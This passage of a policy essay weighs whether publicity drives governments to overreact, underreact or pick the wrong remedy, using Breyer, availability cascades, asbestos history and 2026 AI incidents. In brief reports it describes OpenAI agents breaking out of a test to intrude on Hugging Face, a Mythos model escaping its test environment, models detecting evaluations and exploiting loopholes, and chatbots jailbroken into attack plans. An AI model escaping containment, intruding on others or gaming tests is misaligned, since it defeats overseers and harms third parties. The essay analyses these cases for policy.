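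The government responded with a statement, and no agency is known to have restricted an AI system because of the outages. That seems right on the evidence. Officials had the affected organisations' own diagnoses, and nobody had identified a fault that an order against AI models would correct. But the officials spoke within days of the last failure, when investigators were unlikely to have finished. Saying there was "no indication" of a common cause was defensible then, as long as nobody took it to mean that investigators had ruled one out.

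### The cryptography statement of December 2026

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, disclosed that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer American *post-quantum* standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027, which suggests they believe their own warning.

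Officials had moved before the public knew why. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. It too saw no immediate threat, according to The Record (December 2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*

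Based on public information, a second government's confirmation gives this response a firmer basis than the June order had. The measure also looks proportionate, because it speeds up a change that those networks needed to make anyway and takes nothing out of service. However, a rushed change of encryption could cause failures like those of November. The measure is advice, so there is no restriction to lift. On the day of the announcement, it is impossible to say whether officials will revise it.

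Bitcoin's price immediately fell sharply, even though *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Traders still had some reason to be nervous, because Bitcoin protects its owners' coins with a different kind of cryptography, based on elliptic curves. Withholding the details keeps them from attackers but also prevents everyone else from knowing which systems are at risk.

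Private warnings reached the US government first in both June and December. In June, officials forced a worldwide shutdown within about a day. In December, they gave advice to a limited set of networks, and a foreign agency checked the finding. Keeping a finding out of the news does not by itself lead to a better decision.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Official response and speed | Evidence consulted? | Proportionate? | Provisional? | Changed with the evidence? |
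|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Order limiting data use, 10 days after the leak | Yes, mostly public documents; officials heard OpenAI only afterwards | Doubtful, as OpenAI had fixed the leak | In practice, with published conditions | Yes; service back after four weeks |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Export controls, one day after Amazon's call | Amazon's report; no published government evaluation | Perhaps for a few days, doubtful for longer | No end date | Partly; eased after 14 days, withdrawn after 18 |
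| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Bills within days, a state lawsuit after four months, no known emergency order | Company disclosures; METR's report five weeks after OpenAI's | A narrow order was arguably justified | No measure | No measure |
| Outages, November 2026 | Public statement within days | The affected organisations' own diagnoses | Yes, no fault in an AI system to correct | No measure | No measure |
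| Cryptography, December 2026 | Advice to sensitive networks, three days before the public statement | Yes, in private; Britain confirmed the finding | Apparently | Advice only | Too early to tell |

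## The view that publicity makes governments overreact

The argument that publicity makes governments overreact developed in the United States in the 1990s, when legal scholars tried to explain why some safety rules cost far more per life saved than others. Stephen Breyer, a judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, gathered examples in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life saved, while an EPA rule on hazardous waste implied spending $4.2 billion per life saved, about 42,000 times as much.

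### Breyer's vicious circle

Zubler (1994) retells one of Breyer's cases, a toxic dump in New Hampshire, in a review also titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. An extra $9.3 million of cleanup raised the number of days a year that a child could safely eat dirt there from 70 to 245. The site was a swamp where no children ate dirt, and neither side disputed that most of the volatile chemicals would evaporate by 2000 without the extra work.

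Breyer blamed three things that reinforce one another: public perception, Congress and scientific uncertainty. People fear the risks they hear about. In 1990 the public ranked industrial pollution of waterways as a high priority and cared little about radon, an invisible gas, while the EPA's experts ranked them the other way round. Congress responds to the public with strict laws, but it cannot set detailed scientific standards, so the laws are inconsistent and often fail. People become cynical and more easily frightened because of these failures, and they demand stricter laws.

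Uncertainty makes overreaction more likely. Agencies can't test a chemical on people for decades, so they extrapolate from short tests and animal studies, using assumptions they can't prove. The results look arbitrary to outsiders, so interest groups can plausibly claim that a rule is too weak, and an agency that fears bad publicity tightens it.

On this view, overreaction kills people as well as wasting money. Breyer cited sewage rules meant to save one life every five years. By encouraging cities to burn the waste, the rules would have caused two extra cancer deaths a year, or ten for each death prevented.

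### Availability cascades

Breyer said less about how a mistaken fear takes hold among people who could, in principle, check it. Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) offered a mechanism that starts with the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Suppose a newspaper reports that chemicals have leaked near some houses and that a child is ill. Readers can picture the harm, so it seems likely. Few of them can interpret soil samples, so they treat their neighbours' alarm as evidence, and each person who becomes alarmed gives others more reason to worry. Kuran and Sunstein call this an *informational cascade*.

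Other residents doubt the story but keep quiet, or even say they agree, because they don't want to look stupid or callous. This is a *reputational cascade*, and it strengthens the informational one. A newcomer sees that everyone who speaks is worried, doesn't know that some are pretending, and becomes sincerely worried. As fewer people voice doubts, the remaining doubters begin to wonder what they have missed. The two processes together form an *availability cascade*.

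Even an official who thinks a leak is harmless may exaggerate her concern in case the public later decides it was serious, which Kuran and Sunstein describe as reputational insurance. Organised groups, which they call *availability entrepreneurs*, add to the alarm by choosing vivid cases and passing selected information to journalists. These groups include companies and politicians as well as activists, and most of them probably believe what they say. Journalists have reason to print the information quickly, because an outlet that waits to check a frightening story can lose its audience to one that doesn't.

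Kuran and Sunstein's 1999 article mainly uses the examples of the waste dump at Love Canal in New York State and Alar, a chemical used on apples. They conclude that the same people with the same facts can end up calm or panicked, depending on the first reports. A law passed during a panic can also outlast the evidence for it, because anyone who questions it becomes unpopular and is unlikely to change many minds alone.

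### Probability neglect

A cascade makes a danger seem likely. Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that once people are frightened enough, they hardly consider how likely the danger is. He considered the clearest evidence to be a study that asked people what they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment with some chance of a bad outcome. When the outcome was losing $20, the median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. When it was a painful but not dangerous electric shock, the answers varied much less with the probability.

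The payments were hypothetical, and Sunstein accepted that people pay more attention to probability when they bear the consequences of ignoring it. But voters rarely see what a safety law costs. He expected them to demand one whenever the possible outcome is vivid and terrible, and he thought quoting low odds might not reassure them.

Neglect of probability can also produce too little caution. In another study that Sunstein cites, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. One person can reasonably treat a very small risk as zero, but a government can't, because a risk of 1 in 500,000 spread over 200 million people means about 400 victims. Sunstein also argued in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that vivid reminders of past disasters can persuade people to take precautions they would otherwise skip.

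### The risk-regulation reflex

A similar worry led Dutch officials to set up a government programme. They used the term *risk-regulation reflex* for a habit of responding to each accident or newly discovered risk with strict new rules. In *Building a different approach to risk*, a presentation about the programme, Van Tol (2010) gave the example of an outbreak of legionnaires' disease after a flower show, which led to rules costing businesses and government hundreds of millions of euros.

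The Dutch interior minister asked the WRR, a council that advises the government on long-term policy, how to break the habit of overreacting to accidents. The council replied in 2012 that there was so far "no empirical evidence" that the habit existed. Politicians and civil servants told the council that they felt strong pressure to act after an accident, but nobody had systematically studied what they then did. The known cases were mixed. After a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede in 2000, a minister sought stricter rules, which the government later relaxed. When a chemical plant burned at Moerdijk in 2011, members of parliament asked for a quick survey of similar sites, which the council thought sensible. The Dutch rulebook had grown fairly steadily for thirty years, by about 2% a year.

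The council's objection applies to the American authors too. Love Canal and Alar are well known because they were dramatic, so relying on them to show that governments usually overreact is itself an availability error. Kuran and Sunstein admit to exploiting their readers' reliance on the availability heuristic. The comparisons of cost per life saved are broader evidence, though Kuran and Sunstein, who also use them, cite a sceptical discussion by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling. Even if the figures are right, they show that the United States spent its money badly, and publicity is only one possible reason.

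### The proposed remedies

Breyer wanted a small group of career civil servants, insulated from politics and experienced in several agencies, to compare risks across the whole government and shift money from small risks to large ones. He hoped the group would earn trust by being competent, as the American military had.

Kuran and Sunstein proposed several checks. A committee of Congress would rank risks and revisit laws after the excitement had passed. Outside scientists would review the evidence behind new rules, anonymously if necessary, so that they could question a popular fear without suffering for it. Agencies would have to compare the costs and benefits of a measure before adopting it. Such an analysis helped defeat a proposal to require that small children on aircraft have their own safety seats. The rule would have made flying more expensive, so more families would have driven and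 more people would have died.

They also suggested a public website on the size of different risks. More controversially, they tentatively defended laws that let producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about a product, though they conceded that such laws could deter people from warning about real hazards.

The simplest remedy is to delay new rules. The research institute of the Dutch Christian Democrats proposed a six-month cooling-off period after an accident. It was meant to prevent hasty rule-making, so it need not stop officials from closing a dangerous plant. The difference between making rules and acting in an emergency matters for AI, because an attack may take hours while an investigation can take weeks. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that Congress could wait for such a report before passing a permanent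 law and still act within six months.

These remedies can also counter neglect. Kuran and Sunstein wanted the White House office that reviews regulations to ensure that serious risks received attention. Cost-benefit analysis also supported removing lead from petrol.

### The argument applied to AI

The technology investor Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls the theory the most important idea he has encountered in 20 years. Others make a similar argument without using the theory's terms. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, published in September, warned that "rushed regulation is bad regulation". Lind thinks that people who want a comprehensive AI law wrongly treat AI as one technology, when it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and national security. On this view, existing laws for each field, amended where necessary, would be enough.

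Lind cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, as agreeing. Khan had written, correctly, that AI companies are not exempt from current law, but also that governments should pursue new efforts alongside enforcing it. Lind's proposal also fits some dangers better than others. Existing medical law can govern a chatbot that prescribes drugs, but it is harder to say which field's law covers AI agents that escape a test and break into another company.

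The comparison with Covid is weaker than it looks. Critics of lockdowns can accept that the virus killed millions of people and still argue that the measures cost too much. If the analogy holds, it shows that a government can overreact to a real danger, not that the danger of AI is imaginary. Kuran and Sunstein also describe the tactic of attaching a new issue to a vivid memory, as when campaigners warn of "another Three Mile Island". Lind's headline uses the same tactic to encourage calm.

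A more specific worry is that hasty rules will deprive defenders of capable AI models. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in August 2026, drew this lesson from the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face had asked a commercial frontier model for help responding to the attack, but the model's safety restrictions blocked the request. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers. Williamson argues that skilled attackers will eventually have capable models regardless of the law, so governments should ensure that defenders have them too.

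The incident is evidence that restrictions can hurt defenders, but AI companies imposed those restrictions, not a government acting in a panic. A rule about how companies must contain their own hacking tests would not have kept any model from Hugging Face. The June 2026 order is a better example for Williamson, because for two weeks it took Mythos 5 from organisations using it for defence. But officials issued that order before the press had the story of the jailbreak, so it is poor evidence that publicity makes governments overreact.

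The word "eventually" also matters, because Williamson allows that restrictions may delay attackers. A delay of several months could be valuable if defenders kept their access and used the time to repair their software, but it could be worthless if they lost access too.

### Telling a cascade from justified alarm

Kuran and Sunstein say repeatedly that a belief can spread through a cascade and still be true, and they credit cascades with drawing attention to neglected problems. A simplified version of their informational cascade suggests that such beliefs may be true more often than not.

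Suppose that half of all suspected sites are dangerous, and that each resident near one has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. Residents give their opinions in turn, having heard the earlier ones, and follow their own clue if the evidence is otherwise balanced. If the first two agree, the third should agree with them even if her own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her faces the same choice, so they all repeat the first two residents' opinion. If the first two disagree, the process in effect starts again with the third.

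The first two residents are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. The town therefore settles on the wrong answer in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16%, however many people live there. If a thousand residents had instead written down their clues in secret and counted them, they would almost never have been wrong. Even so, the cascade is right 84% of the time, more often than any single resident. An alarm that spread in this way may still be true, but there is good reason to look for independent evidence.

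The result depends on who speaks first. If campaigners choose the first speakers, the town's opinion may reflect only what the campaigners wanted. The same is true of a company that wants people to feel safe.

The speed of a cascade is a poor guide to whether it is justified. Kuran and Sunstein write that alarm about the ozone layer spread much faster than the scientific evidence accumulated. Yet in a footnote to the same article, they credit cost-benefit analysis with helping to bring about regulation of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. They suggest comparing anonymous surveys with what people say in public, which could reveal hidden doubts. But a survey measures opinion, and most people have no private knowledge of what an AI model can do.

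It is more useful to count the independent observations behind the headlines than the headlines themselves. Hundreds of articles about the Hugging Face break-in were at first based on posts by two companies. In December 2026, by contrast, two companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptography, and a British agency had confirmed the discovery, before most people heard of it. Independent checking can also increase concern. METR's investigation made the Hugging Face break-in look more worrying than OpenAI's first account had.

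The charge of probability neglect is also hard to prove against people who warn of extinction, because it assumes that a reasonable estimate of the probability exists and that they are ignoring it. Sunstein accepts that people who cannot assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case. This doesn't justify every restriction, because a restriction has its own worst case, such as a hospital that can't get help during an attack.

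### Who decides that the experts are right

Expert groups, peer review and cost-benefit tests all depend on someone to judge what the evidence shows. At Breyer's Senate hearings in 1994, Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". The appeals judge Stephen Williams, reviewing Breyer's book in *Risk Regulations and Its Hazards* (1995), repeated a remark that Breyer's solution to most problems was to hand them to a room full of people as smart as himself.

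Breyer answered the complaint about accountability by arguing that Congress and voters can more easily supervise a single group that makes a few large choices and publishes its criteria than many officials making scattered decisions. This is a good reply, but it does not show that the group's conclusions would be scientific. Campaigners writing in Rachel's Hazardous Waste News argued that the guesses used to fill gaps in the data are political judgments. The economist Robert Pollak (1995), in *Regulating Risks*, also questioned whether quantitative risk assessment deserves its scientific standing.

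Replying to a later book by Sunstein, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues went further in *Fear of Democracy* (2005). They argued that fears partly express people's values about how society should work, so a government that treats those fears as mistakes is taking a side in a political dispute. Kuran and Sunstein had partly accepted this in 1999, when they criticized Breyer for relying too heavily on expert rankings. They wrote that people may reasonably mind some deaths more than others, provided they have the facts right.

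Experts can also contribute to overreaction. Kuran and Sunstein note that when outcomes are hard to predict, specialists can be more overconfident than lay people who know how little they know. In their article on the Dutch programme, *The Intractable Citizen and the Single-Minded Risk Expert*, Helsloot and Schmidt (2017) count experts among the causes of disproportionate rules.

Breyer's theory is an awkward fit for AI because it assumes a frightened public and calmer specialists. Many of the most alarming statements about AI come from the people who build it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A government that deferred to experts would have to choose among specialists who disagree, some of whom profit from AI and some of whom may gain attention by warning about it.

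Breyer's promise to publish the criteria may therefore be the part of his plan most useful for AI. If an agency publishes its assumptions about how far a jailbreak could go, other specialists can test them without having to trust the agency or the company. In June 2026 the US government published no such assumptions, so outsiders had little to rely on except Anthropic's own tests and the expert it had consulted.

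## The view that warnings are ignored until publicity forces action

The opposite view starts with dangers that frightened few people. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses, causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States by the EPA's 2003 estimate. It has no smell, no company makes it, and nobody can say which deaths it caused. Breyer cited the public's indifference to radon as a sign that people worry about the wrong things. People who fear that dangers will be neglected see the indifference as the problem, because officials who hear no complaints have little reason to act.

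Familiarity contributes to the risk attenuation that Kasperson and colleagues described. Most car journeys end safely, so drivers' experience reassures them. News coverage doesn't correct this impression, since reporters favour rare and dramatic dangers over common ones.

Officials have their own reasons to wait. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of fourteen case histories, points out that the costs of prevention are tangible, usually immediate, and fall on people who know they bear them, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, come later, and fall on people nobody can yet identify. Publicity can correct the imbalance by identifying one of those people.

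### A hundred years of asbestos

In *Asbestos*, a chapter of that collection, Gee and Greenberg trace the British case from 1898, when Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. Two more inspectors made similar reports in 1909 and 1910. Politicians and officials received all three accounts in widely circulated annual reports, but nobody refuted or acted on them.

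In 1906 a doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked the claim, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. By 1918 insurers in North America were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

A British government study published in 1930 examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a disease that scars the lungs, in a quarter of them and in 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules the next year but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year.

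Television programmes in 1971 and 1975, the second about a factory in Yorkshire, helped bring about an official inquiry, which reported in 1979. The government carried out the inquiry's recommendations only after a two-hour documentary in 1982, *Alice, a Fight for Life*, about a 47-year-old woman who had developed mesothelioma after working at the Yorkshire factory for a few months. Stricter exposure limits and a licensing scheme followed in 1984, and a ban on all asbestos in 1998.

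Doll and others criticised the documentary as unscientific and emotional. He may have been right, but the government first responded to the pressure it created by adopting measures that a committee had already worked out after studying the evidence. This is the most favourable case for publicity, and it depends on someone having done that work beforehand.

A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims the Dutch government expected between 1969 and 2030.

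Gee and Greenberg also explain why the danger remained hard to prove. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories were gradually getting less dusty, so any evidence of harm came from older conditions. Defenders of the industry could always say that present conditions were safe. Something similar can happen with AI in months. By the time outsiders have studied one model, its maker can say that the next has better safeguards, and a critic who expects the next one to be more dangerous can't prove it either.

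The European Environment Agency's collection has the same weakness as the list of famous scares in the argument about overreaction. It includes only dangers that turned out to be real, so it can't show how many early warnings were wrong. The agency did look for false alarms in its second volume, in 2013, and found few. Publicity also only partly explains the action on asbestos. Trade unions, members of parliament and an asbestos worker's widow pressed for years, and newspapers and broadcasters had kept the subject prominent since 1964 without bringing about a ban.

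### Policy windows and focusing events

The inquiry's recommendations were not acted on until the documentary came out three years later. The political scientist John Kingdon explained delays of this kind in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In his account, problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop separately. A law becomes possible when somebody joins the three during a short *policy window*, which may open because of a disaster, an election or a change of officials.

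Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied disasters as *focusing events*, meaning sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at about the same time. A standard example is the oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

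A window closes when attention moves elsewhere, officials feel that a small step has dealt with the matter, or nobody has a workable proposal. Anyone who insists on proof before acting must therefore get it while the window is open. That was feasible for the break-in at Hugging Face, where METR's investigators needed only five weeks, but it would have been hopeless for asbestos. The oil law took 17 months, so a window can also stay open longer than the six-month cooling-off period that the Dutch institute proposed.

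The theory is easier to apply after a law has passed than before, because a bill's success implies that there was a window, while failure suggests there may not have been one. Birkland also found that similar disasters had different effects in different fields, partly because only some fields had organised groups ready to use them.

### The evidence dilemma

For AI, this problem is usually called the *evidence dilemma*. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

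Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence, either. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They take no position on which policy to adopt, which may help explain how people on opposite sides of the next dispute could both contribute to the report.

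### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. The same year, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal policy". The paper called for researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models in June 2026 was a test of this kind.

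Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that setting the standard of evidence too high makes evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening its users in 2023, the company fixed the fault and never published a report on what caused it. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and unprecedented harms have no earlier record. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986.

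Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might use the documents in court. If this advice is typical, companies can avoid creating a liability by not looking hard for risks, and can then truthfully say that they have no evidence of any.

Casper and colleagues' solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry process rules, because these produce the missing information.

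They list 15 measures, including registering frontier models, reporting incidents, commissioning outside risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety. They call the cost of registration practically negligible compared with the risks, which is plausible, but they don't estimate that cost. Outside assessments of every frontier model would cost more, and reports are of little use unless an agency has staff to read them.

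The advocates of evidence-based policy came to support much the same measures. By mid-2025 they were asking governments to make large AI companies disclose their safety practices, to encourage testing before release, to track harm afterwards, and to protect outside researchers from legal action when they probe models in good faith. They also acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited scientific uncertainty to delay regulation, one of Casper and colleagues' main complaints.

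The remaining disagreement is partly about trust. Casper and colleagues pointed out that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. This is a fair reason to read the article more sceptically, but it doesn't show that its argument is wrong, and several of the researchers have since listed such ties in print. Advocates of evidence-based policy also give more attention than the other side to defences that help whether or not AI makes an attack easier, such as repairing insecure software.

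Neither side argued for emergency shutdowns. An order to withdraw a model is substantive regulation, so the case for acting without much evidence doesn't cover it. Casper and colleagues instead support standing duties that would put evidence in officials' hands before an emergency. The other side adds "if-then" rules, which settle in advance what a government will do if particular evidence appears. These rules resemble the triggers used in other emergencies, and they let people agree on a response even if they disagree about whether the danger will arrive.

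### Before and after the break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this argument well. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the public learned of it only because two companies chose to disclose it. Helen Toner, who directs a research centre on technology policy at Georgetown University and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, argued that governments concentrate on testing models before release and overlook what companies do with unreleased ones. As a modest first step, she proposed running the existing tests on a company's best internal models every few months. Later steps might include officials stationed inside AI companies, as bank examiners are in finance.

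Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, told Kahn and Forlini that people he had talked to in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". Campaigners moved quickly to use the incident. By 31 July, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) had called it a "historic inflection point" and demanded a congressional investigation.

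Several earlier incidents had produced much less. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay published in August, lists them:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several attacks. The story reached front pages, and Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims.
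- In April 2026 Anthropic described how its Mythos model had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages. The description was deep inside a 244-page document.

After the July break-in, by contrast, a House subcommittee and fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on the same day, 3 August. The essay suggests that the July break-in drew attention because it made a good story and because the companies themselves stressed that it mattered. If so, the response depended more on how the danger was presented than on its size, since the Mexican theft did far more damage.

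A less cynical explanation is that officials could reasonably have learned more from the July attack than from the three earlier cases. Human attackers directed the Chinese and Mexican operations, whereas nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The essay also notes that OpenAI's model exploited a previously unknown flaw. Of the earlier cases, only the escape of Mythos should clearly have taught officials the same lesson.

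On 15 September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the heads of leading AI companies asking for more government oversight while President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Senator Mark Warner, who had introduced his testing bill on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The harder problem for this view is that Congress had just had such a moment and still hadn't passed a law.

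Later that month Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised a *New York Times* investigation based on more than 20 interviews, which found that governments were falling behind. Two House members, one from each party, had drafted a bill on safety testing in April, but it was still waiting with dozens of others. The bill to require a kill switch had too little support. The chairman of the committee responsible expected no vote until 2027. In Europe, the AI Act largely exempted research and testing before release, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the break-in. The European Commission's AI safety unit had about 40 people.

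Publicity after July therefore got officials' attention but had not produced a federal law by late September. Kingdon's theory is consistent with this, because a problem and a proposal aren't enough when the president is opposed. Democrats, who had pressed harder for AI rules, then won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely, though a bill would still need Trump's signature. If a law passes in 2027, the election may have contributed as much as the break-in.

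The June order against Fable 5 showed that governments can act without publicity, and after July publicity was not enough to produce a law.

### Crying wolf

If publicity makes governments act, people who want action have a reason to issue public warnings often. Their audience may tire of these warnings. In the *cry-wolf effect*, people respond less to warnings after earlier ones have proved false.

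Weather warnings offer the best evidence because they are frequent and it soon becomes clear which were right. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths.

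Other researchers have found that false alarms have little or no effect. Dow and Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), studied Carolinas residents who had faced evacuation orders for two hurricanes in the same summer, and concluded that the first false alarm had little influence on whether they left for the second. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that the actual rate of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person would take shelter. Both studies rely on what people said they did or would do. Simmons and Sutter used data on who was hurt, which is a better measure of behaviour but could also reflect other differences between places.

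In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads with advice from a system that sometimes gave false alarms. A very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

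A warning that gives no probability leaves listeners to guess how much a year without disaster counts against it. In an invented example, a listener thinks it equally likely that a campaigner is right about a danger or that there is no danger at all. If the campaigner says there is a 10% chance of disaster this year and nothing happens, the listener's confidence in the campaigner should fall only from 50% to about 47%. After five such warnings and five quiet years, it should still be about 37%. If the campaigner had put the chance at 90%, one quiet year should cut it from 50% to about 9%.

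AI warnings are often hard to judge by what happens afterwards. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, as warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. If no takeover happens, sceptics will probably call the warning false, even though a risk of a few percent usually doesn't lead to disaster.

Tornado warnings also come from a public agency with nothing to sell. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later, saying it had so far seen no strong evidence of it. The caution may have been reasonable, but people have cited the episode ever since as a publicity stunt. Kahn and Forlini report that more recent warnings raise the same suspicion, because a company that calls its model dangerous also advertises how capable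 it is. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" to obtain rules that would hamper smaller competitors.

However, repeated alarms can have a cumulative effect when they are true. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not have led to regulation by itself, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed American officials. The incidents before July evidently hadn't stopped Congress from responding to the next one.

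Campaigners can spoil this accumulation by adding weak cases to strong ones. Kornbluh opens her article, published on 30 November, with the outages at banks and the NSA, although nobody had found an attacker or a malfunctioning model behind them, and then declares that the AI emergency has arrived. Her next example is much stronger. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in under 12 hours. A reader who knew that the first example was doubtful might have stopped before the second.

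## The view that publicity leads governments to the wrong remedy

Some people fear that governments overreact and others that they do too little, but a third view is that how much governments do matters less than what they target. A government can respond quickly and at reasonable cost to a real danger and still achieve little because the account officials heard gave the wrong cause. This may have happened with EDB, when the EPA's focus on food and groundwater kept leaded gasoline out of the discussion.

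Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, has made the fullest case for this view about AI. She wrote *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) eight days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. She sorted the reactions into three accounts of how the break-in happened and argued that Congress was acting on the wrong one.

### Three accounts of the break-in

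On one account, the break-in happened because OpenAI's models are so good. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had acted autonomously. People who hold this view ask little of governments because they expect companies and scientists to solve such problems together.

Others agreed that the models are that good and were frightened. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI compared frontier models to biological weapons and renewed a call for an international ban on superintelligent AI. If the models themselves are the problem, the obvious remedies are to ban them or to make sure someone can switch them off. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced that week, takes the second approach.

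Many security specialists had a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had contained its test badly. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), thought a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have done much the same in most networks. He thought the news surprised only people who had assumed that OpenAI's *sandboxes*, the sealed environments in which it tests models, were more secure.

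If carelessness was the cause, the remedies are the ones governments use on careless companies. Klonick lists compulsory incident reports, independent audits of containment and testing, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for companies' own hacking tests. She thinks the evidence supports carelessness as the cause, and she argues that a kill switch does nothing about a company that lowered its own safeguards with no outside oversight and no clear liability. Like Toner, she objects that AI rules mostly overlook models that a company uses only internally.

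Klonick also worries that early choices are hard to undo. Her example is the privacy rules that led websites to show cookie notices. Even for people who know that the notices do little, building a majority to replace them is much harder than writing a better rule at the start would have been. That is a good reason to choose carefully, but it applies to audits and liability rules as well as to kill switches. It also applies more to laws than to orders. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, whereas a statute giving officials a permanent power to issue such orders could last for decades.

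### Criti-hype

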